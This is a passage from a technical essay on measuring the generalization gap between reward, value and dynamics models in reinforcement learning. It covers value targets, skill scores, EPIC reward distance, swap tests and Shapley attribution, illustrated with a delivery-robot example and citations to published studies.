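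Bootstrapped targets aren't always harmful, though. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that networks for earlier stages of a task can learn useful features from an imperfect value estimate, even at stages without rewards. Their proof covers a specially constructed family of problems, in which the agent explores at random and collects new episodes for every update. It also uses a separate network for each stage, so an update at one stage can't disturb the estimates at the next. Bengio and colleagues blame this kind of interference for poor generalization.

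### A ladder of targets

To find out how much the targets contribute to the robot's generalization drop, the experimenter can fix the policy and train the value function on successively better targets:

| Target | How to compute it | Error left in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped | One reward plus the learner's next estimate | Mostly bias, which changes during training |
| Multi-step | $n$ rewards plus the learner's estimate after $n$ steps | Usually less bias, more variance |
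| Observed return | All rewards until the episode ends | Variance |
| Exact value | Calculated from a simulator | None, or a little sampling error |

Every version should use the same recorded states, loss, network size and number of updates. Each should also start from a fresh network, since features learned from bad targets may persist.

The multi-step target is

$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

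*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes $n=1$ as extreme bootstrapping and $n=\infty$ as none, and notes that the effect of bootstrapping is still hard to analyse theoretically. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 15-step target passes on 86% of any error in the value estimate it bootstraps from. Its main benefit is that errors accumulate over fewer bootstrapping steps. If the network adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction every time it fits a target, the accumulated error over many bootstrapping steps approaches $0.01/(1-0.99^n)$, which is 1 for one-step targets and 0.07 for 15-step targets.

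Moving from bootstrapping to observed returns can make the value function worse because it increases variance. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the two for a model that predicts whether a robot's attempt will succeed. Both methods estimate the same probability, but training on observed outcomes labels every moment of an attempt with its final success or failure. Bootstrapping gave more consistent predictions during an attempt and distinguished successes from failures about equally well. So a step up the ladder won't necessarily reduce the generalization drop.

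Observed returns are also biased if the recording stops before the episode does. A reward received after 100 steps still counts for 37% of its full amount, so cutting off the robot's log there could leave out a substantial part of the return.

For the exact values, the experimenter can solve one equation per state in a small building:

$$V^\pi(s) = r^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^\pi(s' \mid s)\,V^\pi(s')$$

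Here $r^\pi$ is the expected reward and $P^\pi$ is the transition probability under the policy. In a larger building, she can reset the simulator to the same state many times and average the returns. In the corridor example, 1,000 runs starting 20 steps away would reduce the standard error to 0.013.

She should score all four versions against exact values, in both familiar and new rooms. Even a perfect value function would have a mean squared error of 0.17 against single returns from that cell, because it can't predict whether the counter will be open.

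Any generalization drop that remains with exact training values is not due to target noise. However, exact values also contain information that the record lacks. If the policy sometimes delivers to a grey counter but the record contains no such delivery, the exact values of nearby states still reflect its reward. Exact values may therefore improve on observed returns partly because they cover rewards better, not only because they have lower variance.

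### A precedent with exact solutions

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, used a similar approach to find out what goes wrong in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action under the best policy. They chose eight environments small enough to calculate the correct values. Their first algorithm used its current value estimates to compute exact targets for all states and actions. The second used sampled transitions instead, and the third also used a replay buffer.

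To isolate the harm from bootstrapping, Fu and colleagues compared the result of the exact algorithm with the closest approximation to the correct values that the same network could represent. The difference was large for small networks. They suggest that a bootstrapping network has to represent every intermediate value function on the way to the solution, not just the final one. Large networks had much less trouble, and values grew out of control in only 0.9% of the experiments.

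One study tested the effect of moving targets by updating them more slowly. This usually slowed learning without improving the result, although the two smallest networks did slightly better. Sampling error and limited network capacity mattered more than the moving targets. Training on a broader spread of states and actions also tended to help.

This need not conflict with the results on interference, because the experiments measured different things. Fu and colleagues measured values and returns in the environment where the agent trained. A network that memorizes each state separately could do well on that test and still fail in a new environment. Their method would need a second set of environments, also with exact values, to measure how much performance drops outside training.

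### When dynamics generalize from the same data and values don't

Better targets might not close the gap, because the same transitions can reveal more about dynamics than about values. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a theorem about this for deterministic environments with a known reward function. Let $D$ be the data, and suppose the learner knows which sets of dynamics are possible. Write $H_M(D)$ for the optimal value functions of all the dynamics that fit the data, and $H_B(D)$ for the possible optimal value functions that satisfy the Bellman equation on every recorded transition, meaning that an action's value equals its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Then

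$$H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$$

Learning the dynamics first therefore never leaves more candidate value functions than learning values directly, and it sometimes leaves fewer.

For example, suppose the robot knows that either all doors in a building open when pushed or none do. One door in its room leads to a dead-end closet, and another leads to the only counter. The robot has pushed only the closet door, which opened. A learner that models the dynamics can conclude that the counter door opens too. But the value function for a building where no doors open gives 0 to both pushing the closet door and being in the closet, so it fits the recorded transition perfectly. Even given the exact value of the recorded push, a value learner couldn't tell that the counter door is worth pushing, because pushing the closet door has value 0 whether or not the doors open.

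If every door could behave differently, observing the closet door would give no information about the counter door, and the advantage would disappear. Young and colleagues prove that the two sets are equal for a tabular model, which allows every possible combination of transitions.

Young and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks in a 3 × 3 maze, where the agent loses a point per step until it reaches the goal. The training data contained every transition in mazes with one wall but only some transitions in two mazes with two walls. One agent learned action values directly from the data by bootstrapping. The others learned a dynamics model, then trained the same kind of value function on rollouts of 1 or 10 steps. They checked whether the agents chose the right action in every cell of the two-wall mazes.

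| Data from the two-wall mazes | Values learned directly | 1-step rollouts | 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only the path to the goal | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only the cell furthest from the goal | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The dynamics model predicted the agent's position almost perfectly throughout the two-wall mazes. The value function was trained directly on the same data, with a dense and simple reward, but it failed when the data covered only the path to the goal. It probably followed what was usually best in the one-wall mazes. The same bootstrapping method succeeded with all the transitions, so bootstrapping alone doesn't explain the failure.

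This is good evidence that a gap between dynamics and values can remain when both are learned from the same data. But the mazes were tiny, and the directly trained value function still bootstrapped from actions it had never seen in the two-wall mazes. Nobody trained it on exact values for the recorded transitions, which would have shown whether better targets help it choose among actions missing from the data.

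In larger experiments, Young and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same number of updates and the same number of real or imagined transitions per update. In randomly generated mazes and a grid of buttons that the agent had to switch on, agents with a suitable learned model did better than those using replay once the tasks became complex enough. In an open grid whose cells had no shared structure, agents with a learned model did worse than those using replay, and the gap grew with the size of the grid.

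A third task shows why returns are a poor measure of model accuracy. The agent had to send signals up several pipes so that they all reached the ends at the same time. With nine pipes, random actions succeed about once in 387 million attempts. Some learned models led to better performance than the true dynamics and rewards, apparently because they wrongly predicted partial rewards when only some signals had arrived. These errors gave the agent a hint about what to try next.

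### How values combine parts that dynamics keep separate

*MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for values to generalize worse than dynamics even with perfect targets. A dynamics model can often treat objects separately, but a value function has to account for everything that will happen later. In the paper's example, when pool balls are far apart, each ball's next movement is independent of the others, but the best shot depends on where all of them are because they may collide later.

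The robot has a similar problem if ten doors stand between it and the counters. Whether it gets through the next door depends only on whether that door is locked. The value of its current position may depend on the state of all ten doors, which can be locked or unlocked in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. A network trained on exact values for some of these combinations would still have to generalize to the rest.

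Pitis and colleagues accept that value functions may generalize well in some cases, such as when objects never interact or when the values have some other regularity that a network can learn. But they expect the parts of complex natural systems to become entangled quickly over time.

Their experiments also show that dynamics models don't automatically recombine familiar parts. In a simple navigation task, they trained models on horizontal and vertical trips along two sides of a square, then tested them on new combinations of familiar positions and movements. An ordinary network's error rose almost sevenfold, from 0.0014 to 0.0095. When a network was given information about which variables affect each other, its error rose only from 0.0023 to 0.0033.

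They then used the second kind of model to generate training data for agents. In a robot task, the recordings showed the arm sweeping one of two boxes to the side of a table, but the test required sweeping both. An agent trained on the recordings alone succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding generated data raised its success rate to 39%, and adding generated data that covered the box positions more evenly raised it to 84%. Without the information about which variables interact, the corresponding rates were 29% and 26%.

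These results support using a dynamics model to supply data the value function lacks. They don't measure the component gap, because the dynamics model received information that a directly trained value function did not, and the tests measured success instead of value accuracy.

The long horizon, rather than reward, could also cause a gap. To check this, the experimenter can extend the placebo from deliveries to values by training a second network to predict the discounted number of future badge unlockings under the same policy, with exact targets and similar coverage. If both networks fail equally in new rooms, the difficulty is probably predicting far ahead. If only the value function fails, the cause must be some unmatched difference between deliveries and unlockings.

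### When the policy is the weak point

An agent can also fail in a new situation because its policy makes poor use of a good value function. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They varied the amounts of data for the value function and the policy separately, across eight environments and more than 15,000 training runs. They trained the value function first, so the policy couldn't affect it.

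How agents derived a policy from the values often mattered more than how they learned the values. In a walking task, agents that differed only in their value-learning method scored 94 and 99 when the policy imitated recorded actions, with more weight on those that the value function rated highly. They scored 191 and 193 when the policy directly sought high-value actions while staying close to the data. The main exception was a large maze with sparse rewards and long routes, where the value-learning method mattered more.

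Park and colleagues also compared the agents' actions with those of expert policies. When the agents continued training on new experience, their actions often became more accurate in the states they reached on their own, but not in the states from the original dataset. The agents had apparently already learned nearly all they could about familiar states, and failed because their policies didn't generalize to new ones.

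In many tasks, nudging each action toward what the frozen value function rated more highly improved performance. The value function must therefore have contained useful information about these states that the policy had not learned. This is some evidence that values can generalize better than policies, but Park and colleagues didn't compare values with dynamics. For the robot, a failed delivery in a new room therefore isn't enough to show that the value function is wrong there.

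### Correct objective, wrong value

A value function can be wrong in a new room even when the objective is right. The correct value depends on the reward, the dynamics and the policy, so it can change while the reward stays the same.

Suppose every delivery succeeds, and the robot has learned that a certain kind of hallway is 20 steps from a counter. It assigns the hallway a value of $0.99^{20}$, or 0.82. In a new building, a locked door makes the route 50 steps long, so the correct value is 0.61. The estimate is too high by 0.21, although the robot still predicts rewards correctly. The same error would occur in the old building if a software update made the robot drive more cautiously and take 50 steps to cover the same distance.

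To test whether the reward model is at fault, the experimenter can recalculate the values using the learned reward model, the new building's true dynamics, and the robot's current policy. If the result is 0.61, the reward model is right about this route, and the original error came from an outdated estimate of how long the trip takes. If the result is still wrong, the reward model is making errors somewhere on the route, such as failing to recognize the new counter.

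## Scoring the components on one scale and dividing up the gap

The errors of the delivery robot's three models are measured in different units: squared pixel brightness for the dynamics model, squared reward for the reward model, and squared discounted reward for the value function. Subtracting one error from another is therefore meaningless. The size of each error also depends on arbitrary choices. If the reward per delivery were 10 instead of 1, the squared reward error would be 100 times larger, even though the model would be no worse at predicting deliveries.

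The percentage of correct predictions has no units, but it overstates how well a model predicts rare events. A reward model that always predicts 0 is right 99.8% of the time. Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* describes the same problem in weather forecasting. In summer, it rains in Los Angeles on about one day in 100, so a forecaster who always says "no rain" is right about 99% of the time. The robot's earlier test avoided this problem by making half of the cases deliveries, but there is no equally simple way to balance a test of images or values.

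### Skill scores

Forecasters therefore distinguish accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, lists the usual references as random chance, persistence (predicting no change) and climatology (the long-run average). If $E$ is a model's error and $E_{\text{base}}$ is the error of the reference, or baseline, then

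$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E}{E_{\text{base}}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, a model that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A natural baseline for the robot's dynamics model is to repeat the last image. For the reward model and the value function, it is to predict the average.

In the robot's record, the red-counter rule is right 99.99% of the time and removes 95% of the baseline's squared error, so its skill is 0.95. If deliveries are equally common in the new rooms but no counter there is red, the rule predicts 0 everywhere. Its accuracy falls by only 0.19 percentage points, to 99.8%, but its skill falls from 0.95 to 0.

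Skill scores can also mislead, because they depend on the baseline's error. If the robot records images more often, consecutive images become more alike, and a baseline that repeats the last image becomes harder to beat. The baseline's error can also change between the familiar and the shifted test. If deliveries are twice as common in the new building, the baseline's error doubles from 0.002 to 0.004, and a reward model whose error stays at 0.001 rises in skill from 0.5 to 0.75 without predicting any better. The experimenter should therefore report the raw errors too, and keep the delivery rate the same in both tests if possible.

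Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, makes three further criticisms. One is that noise can make a perfect score unattainable. For example, if every test case started from the same cell and the counter was closed half the time, even the correct value would have a skill of 0 against single returns. A fairer score divides the improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible:

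$$\frac{E_{\text{base}} - E}{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Wheatcroft points out that forecasters never know $E_{\text{best}}$, the error of the best possible forecast. An experimenter with a simulator can estimate it, or avoid the problem by scoring the value function against exact values.

The next criticism is that skill scores are biased in small samples. If two forecasting systems are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the skill of one relative to the other should be 0, but its expected value over $N$ forecasts is $1 - N/(N-2)$, which is −0.25 for 10 forecasts and −0.02 for 100. The robot's baseline is a constant, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. Small samples are still a danger, though, because 1,000 randomly chosen test transitions contain only about two deliveries.

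Wheatcroft also finds skill scores hard to interpret and prefers the plain difference between two errors. That works for comparing two reward models, but not for comparing a reward model with a dynamics model. Measuring both errors in bits would give them the same unit, but a reward label carries only 0.021 bits on average, while a movement can carry up to 2.32 bits, so the reward model could never improve by as much. Comparing the two therefore seems to require some kind of proportion.

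Pooling test cases from places with different event rates can also inflate the skill score. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) simulated 40,000 days of forecasts for two imaginary islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond each island's average. The more the islands' climates differed, the higher the pooled skill score was, although the forecasters had no skill on either island.

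The same could happen with the robot. Suppose 90% of its attempts to hand over a parcel succeed in one room and 10% in another, and a reward model predicts the room's success rate for every attempt. Its mean squared error is 0.09 in both rooms. If the rooms have equal numbers of attempts, the pooled average is 50% and the baseline's error is 0.25, so the model's pooled skill is 0.64. Its skill within each room is 0. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and then averaging.

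### The EPIC distance between reward functions

A reward model can predict every reward incorrectly and still lead to the right behaviour. Doubling every reward or adding a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Reward models trained on human preferences have no natural scale, so their squared error means little.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores such differences, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

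$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left[m(s') - \bar m\right]$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$ if the experimenter draws the action and the next state at random from distributions she chooses, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. The added terms cancel any shaping. The next step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted functions over a chosen set of transitions, which gives the distance

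$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance runs from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 1 for opposite ones. Shen and colleagues use only the correlation step to compute the scores they report for their five text environments.

EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that don't show in an agent's behaviour. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grid worlds, two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it take a detour to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

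Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance between two reward functions bounds how much return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong one, even under new dynamics. But the bound contains a factor of $16/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,600 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so it is informative only for very small distances. It also assumes that the chosen transitions include all those the optimal policies produce.

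That assumption matters a lot. To break their own method, Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage for a maze task. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way place, where it is higher than at the real goal. They measured its distance from the true reward on three sets of transitions:

| Policy that produced the transitions | Distance from Mirage to the true reward |
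|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| Expert | 0.00005 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 |

The random policy rarely reached the misleading place, and the expert had no reason to go there. The mixture got past the wall and then wandered off the direct route. On the random policy's data, Mirage had a smaller distance than a reward model trained on correct labels, which scored 0.036. But agents trained on Mirage earned an average return of −30.4, while those trained on the correctly labeled reward model earned −5.5 and those trained on the true reward earned −5.2.

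The delivery robot's record has the same weakness. With the correlation step alone, the red-counter rule is 0.11 from the true reward on the original record. If the robot had spread the same number of deliveries evenly over ten counters, only one of them red, the distance would be 0.58. Neither the rule nor the true reward changes between the two cases, so a distance is hard to interpret without a description of the transitions.

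The conversion step also pairs states that may be far apart. The robot's building has 500 × 5 × 500, or 1.25 million, combinations of cell, action and next cell, but only 2,500 are possible if each action from a given cell always has the same result. The reward model would have to score the robot teleporting between floors, for which it has no training data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, show that such queries can make EPIC useless for comparing learned rewards, and propose drawing next states from a transition model instead. For the robot, that model should be the simulator, since using the learned dynamics would mix dynamics errors into the reward model's score. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments,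 so larger ones need a sample.

The robot's rewards have a fixed scale, so an ordinary skill score is enough for them. Where only an EPIC distance $D$ is available, we can roughly convert it to a skill score, because $\rho = 1 - 2D^2$ and $\rho^2$ is the skill a reward model would have after the best possible rescaling. The single-environment models that Shen and colleagues trained had an average distance of 0.287 in their own environments and 0.600 in the others, which corresponds to skills of about 0.70 and 0.08. These skills are approximate because they are converted from average distances.

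### Errors a reward model inherits

When an agent plans, its reward model mostly scores states that the dynamics model generated. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows how this can go wrong in a simple video game where a spaceship shoots at three targets. A hit earns a reward of 10, or 20 in the bullseye, and the screen shows an explosion. The dynamics model predicted each pixel from a surrounding patch too small to include the bullet below the target, so it generated deformed explosions. These never occur in the game, so no amount of real data determines what reward they should get.

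To separate the two sources of error, the experimenter can start the simulator and the learned dynamics model in the same state and give both the same actions. Call the real states $s_t$ and the generated ones $z_t$. The reward model's own error is the difference between $\hat R(s_t,a_t)$ and the true reward $R(s_t,a_t)$. What Talvitie calls the hallucinated reward error compares $\hat R(z_t,a_t)$ with that same true reward. For deterministic environments, and actions chosen without looking at the state, he proved that the error in the value of a plan of $T$ steps is at most

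$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)\right|$$

The formula has no separate term for dynamics errors. An incorrect generated state does no harm if it gets the right reward.

Suppose the robot's reward model has a skill of 0.95 in familiar rooms, on both real and generated states. In new rooms, its skill is 0.50 on real states and 0.35 on generated ones. The 0.45 drop on real states comes from the reward model itself and belongs in the component gap. The further 0.15 drop on generated states arises because the dynamics model generated bad states, and counting it against the reward model would overstate the gap by a third. A value function can inherit errors from both models.

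### Swap tests

Another way to find the weak component is to replace one component with the ground truth, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much the agent improves. In October 2026, Zhao, Ye and colleagues ran such a test in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* A world action model predicts images of a robot carrying out a task and uses them to choose the robot's actions. They split this system into a world model, which predicts the images, and an inverse-dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one image to the next. They kept the inverse-dynamics model fixed and changed where the images came from. The table shows success rates on unseen tasks from two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, with a range where two world models differed.

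| Source of the actions | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy version |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed | 72.3% | 66.7% |
| Inferred from recorded images | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| Inferred from predicted images | 0.3–0.4% | 1.6–1.9% |

On LIBERO, inferring the actions lowered success by about 15 percentage points, and switching to predicted images eliminated nearly all of the remaining 57. The predicted backgrounds were detailed, but the grippers were often flat or physically impossible. Zhao and colleagues then trained the world models with an additional loss that penalized images from which the inverse-dynamics model inferred the wrong action. This raised success on LIBERO to 47.0% and 51.7%. The world models had apparently learned too little about the few pixels that mattered, despite having thousands of pixel targets per image, so counting pixels would greatly overstate their supervision density.

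This result isn't evidence that dynamics generalize worse than rewards, because the system has no reward model. Its world models receive an instruction in words and predict a successful attempt, so they have to model what the task requires as well as how objects move. The training data were also unmatched, since the inverse-dynamics model had 9,637 hours of robot data from many sources. That model learned from real images, so it may fail on generated images that are only slightly odd, which would be another case of inherited error.

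Replacing a learned component with the true one can make an agent perform worse. In Talvitie's game, the true reward function recognized only exact explosions. When the dynamics model could produce only deformed ones, planning with the true reward function failed, and a learned reward model did better. The best results came from a reward model trained on generated states. When the dynamics model had also been trained on generated states, the agent did about as well as one planning with a perfect model.

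Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) report a more extreme case in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that learn a model from a fixed dataset and then train on short rollouts inside that model. When they replaced the learned model with the true environment, the score of a leading method on one walking dataset fell from 115.2 to 7.7, where 100 is roughly expert level. This result contradicts researchers' earlier assumption that errors in the learned model limited these agents.

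The value function caused the failure. Some states can only be reached at the last step of a rollout. Their values serve as targets for earlier states, but no update corrects them, so overestimates spread and grow. Earlier methods had hidden this problem by penalizing states where the learned model was uncertain, but that penalty vanishes when the model is perfect. In a toy environment, inserting the correct values for 0.4% of states solved the problem.

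A single swap can therefore point to the wrong component. The experimenter should test all eight agents that combine learned or true dynamics, rewards and values, but rely mainly on direct scores for each component.

### Why return alone misleads

Return is the easiest thing to measure, but you can learn little about the reward model from it. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach states A, B and C. Its user prefers A to B and B to C, but it has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It correctly goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

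Some agents do well with no correct reward information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used five algorithms to train about 16,000 agents on fixed datasets. For some agents, they replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negative of the true rewards. On many datasets these agents performed well, and a few beat agents trained on the true rewards.

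This happens because pessimistic algorithms avoid situations that are missing from the data, and the data often favour good behaviour. In the hopper task, where a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, an episode ends when the robot falls. The long episodes are therefore the successful ones, and an agent that only tries to stay within the data learns to keep going. Li and colleagues also found the effect on manipulation tasks, which they tested with 50 goals missing from the training data, so good results in new situations don't prove that a reward model has generalized.

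They recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. If the delivery robot completes 80% of its deliveries in new rooms with its learned reward model and 70% with a reward of zero everywhere, the reward model accounts for at most 10 points of its success. This control is especially useful when the experimenter changes coverage, because Li and colleagues found that agents depended more on correct rewards when the data contained more varied behaviour. Broader data could therefore improve the robot's reward model but also make its remaining errors more harmful, so return might not change much.

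### The full experiment

No published study seems to have measured the component gap with both density and coverage controlled. For the robot, the experiment would have four conditions:

| | Original coverage | Matched coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original density | 200 deliveries, 190 at the red counter | 200 deliveries, 20 at each of ten counters |
| Matched density | 5,000 deliveries, nearly all at the red counter | 5,000 deliveries, 500 at each of ten counters |

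The 5,000 deliveries match the 5,000 informative events in the dynamics data. Only the reward model trains on the extra deliveries, and both models use the same frozen encoder, so the dynamics model is the same in all four conditions.

Density and coverage are hard to separate completely. If 5% of the 5,000 deliveries are away from the red counter, as in the original record, their number rises from 10 to 250, which also improves coverage. If she keeps the number at 10, they make up only 0.2% of the deliveries, and the network may ignore them. Keeping it at 10 is stricter, because the extra deliveries then contain no new evidence against the red-counter rule. She has to decide before she sees the results.

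She should also fix the shift in advance, including the new rooms, the test cases and the baselines for the skill scores. Otherwise she could try ten shifts and report the one with the largest gap. When coverage is matched, she should use coverage checks to confirm that the test is about equally unfamiliar to both models.

In each condition she trains seven networks: the dynamics and reward models, four value functions (one for each kind of target, from bootstrapped to exact), and a placebo predictor of unrewarded badge unlockings, which match the deliveries in number and concentration. She repeats everything with ten random seeds, each with newly collected data and different starting parameters. The total is 4 × 10 × 7, or 280 networks, which is feasible for a small simulated building but probably not for an agent the size of Dreamer 4.

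### Dividing up an invented gap

Suppose the dynamics model's skill falls from 0.95 in familiar rooms to 0.90 in new ones. The reward model also scores 0.95 in familiar rooms in every condition, but its skill in new rooms varies:

| Condition | Reward skill in new rooms | Reward drop | Component gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matched | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Density matched | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
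| Coverage matched | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Both matched | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Matching density alone removes 0.15 of the gap, and matching coverage alone removes 0.25. These add up to 0.40, the whole raw gap, but matching both in the last condition still leaves a gap of 0.08, which someone who ran only the first three conditions would miss. The two remedies overlap, presumably because some of the reward model's errors on new-room deliveries can be fixed by either one.

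The share that each confound gets therefore depends on the order in which she removes them:

| Order | Due to density | Due to coverage | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density first | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Coverage first | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Density accounts for 38% of the raw gap if she matches it first and 18% if she matches it second. Neither order is more correct than the other. Write $g$ for the gap, with a subscript for whatever has been matched. The average for density is then

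$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(g_{\text{none}} - g_{\text{density}}) + (g_{\text{coverage}} - g_{\text{both}})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15 + 0.07) = 0.11$$

This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a total among contributors whose effects overlap. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to divide a model's loss of performance among several changes in the data it receives after training. The paper estimates the effect of each combination of changes by reweighting existing data, whereas the robot experiment trains new models for each combination. For the value function, the experimenter could add bootstrapped versus exact targets as another factor, which would make eight conditions and six orders to average over.

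The average is a reasonable summary, but it is the wrong number for some decisions. If the robot's owner can afford only one remedy, the relevant figures are the reductions from the starting point, which are 0.25 for coverage and 0.15 for density. If the company has already collected many more deliveries at the red counter, better coverage would remove another 0.17.

The remaining gap of 0.08 also has to be compared with the placebo's gap when both factors are matched. If the placebo's gap is 0.06, only 0.02 of the 0.08 is specific to deliveries. If the placebo's gap is about zero, the whole 0.08 comes from some property of deliveries that the placebo doesn't share. That would be evidence for an asymmetry, though the property might be uninteresting, such as counters being harder to recognize than badge readers.

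Whether such small values can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of seeds and how much results vary between them. Suppose the gap in each condition has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. With ten seeds, the standard error of each gap is 0.016, so a remaining gap of 0.08 is clearly above zero. The overlap between density and coverage combines all four gaps, so its standard error is 0.032. With three seeds, that standard error rises to 0.058, and an overlap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. A difference of 0.02 between the reward model and the placebo would be too small to establish even with ten seeds, unless the two vary together from seed to seed.

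### A checklist for published gaps

Someone who cites a published gap as evidence that objectives are inherently harder to generalize should be able to answer these questions:

1. Did the researchers score the dynamics and reward predictions directly, or infer their quality from the agent's behaviour or return?
2. What simple baseline did they compare each model with, and what were the raw errors?
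3. How many rewarded events did the test contain, and how many different places or objects did they involve?
4. Was the test equally unfamiliar to both models, considering only the inputs that matter to each?
5. How many informative events did each model train on, and how many of them contradicted the likely stand-ins for the true rule?
6. Did the reward model score real states or states that the dynamics model had generated?
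7. If the gap concerns values, what targets did the value function train on, and did the researchers test it against exact values or single returns?
8. Did they match density and coverage separately and together, and does the result change if they thin the dynamics data instead of adding reward data?
9. Did an equally rare, unrewarded event show a similar gap?
10. Did they choose the shift before seeing the results, and is the gap large compared with the variation between seeds?
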